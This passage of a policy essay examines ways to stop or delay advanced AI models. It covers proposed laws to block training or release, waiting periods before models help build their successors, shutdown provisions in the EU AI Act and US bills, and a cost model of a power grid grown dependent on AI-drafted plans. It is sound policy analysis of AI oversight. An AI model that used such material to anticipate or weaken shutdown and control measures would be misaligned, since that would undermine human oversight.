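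The government could clearly enforce a refusal, but it never published its order or stated the legal basis. As a result, others had no clear rule in advance, as with Lehman in 2008.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation that would give the government a similar power over the most advanced AI models. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

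Blocking a model during training would leave hospitals and power grids with the models they already use. Most of the loss would fall on the developer, and rivals under the same law would face the same review if they tried to take advantage of the delay. The power to block a model would be harder to use if the government was waiting for that model, for example to defend its computer networks. The proposal offers less help with an older model that turns out to be dangerous after thousands of organizations depend on it.

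Amodei also proposes a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable model to improve future models, so that AI systems don't improve their successors faster than people can check them. The law would require 60 to 90 days, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

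A waiting period holds a model back without anyone having to declare it dangerous, which avoids the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. But when the period ends, the developer can go ahead unless someone refuses, and the checking may not be finished. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A 14-day wait would have ended well before the audit, and a 60-day wait would have ended at about the same time as the audit.

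Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead list in advance the checks that a developer must complete before its next major step, however long they take, so missing evidence would delay the work. They would also publish how long each model took to build and to check. The rule would become binding only after enough companies had signed, to avoid punishing whichever company went first.

Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and argues that nobody should rely on large companies to regulate themselves. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Congress may not pass any of these proposals soon. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation.

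Existing laws contain few rules for stopping AI systems already in use. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other sets of AI rules and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. The EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a way to halt safely, but does not specify who may order a halt or when the system may restart. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that enforcing the Act against AI agents takes technical expertise that governments struggle to provide.

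Two American bills came closer to addressing the grid's problem. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Neither bill would require a grid operator to keep enough planners to cope with a shutdown.

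A grid regulator could do that by reviewing each step toward dependence. The utility would need permission to retire a manual procedure or lay off its planners, and would get it only if a drill showed that refusing an AI-drafted plan would still cost less than, say, 15. The regulator would be refusing a staff cut, which is much easier than refusing the plan that keeps the power on.

A grid already in year four would have to rebuild its planning staff first. Suppose new planners cost 4 a year and need two years of training. In each of those years the board would lose 24: 20 from the bad plans it still had to approve and 4 for the planners. From the third year it would gain 6 a year. Over three years it would lose 42, compared with 60 if it did nothing. But over the first two it would lose 48 instead of 40, so a board whose members had only two years left would have no reason to start.
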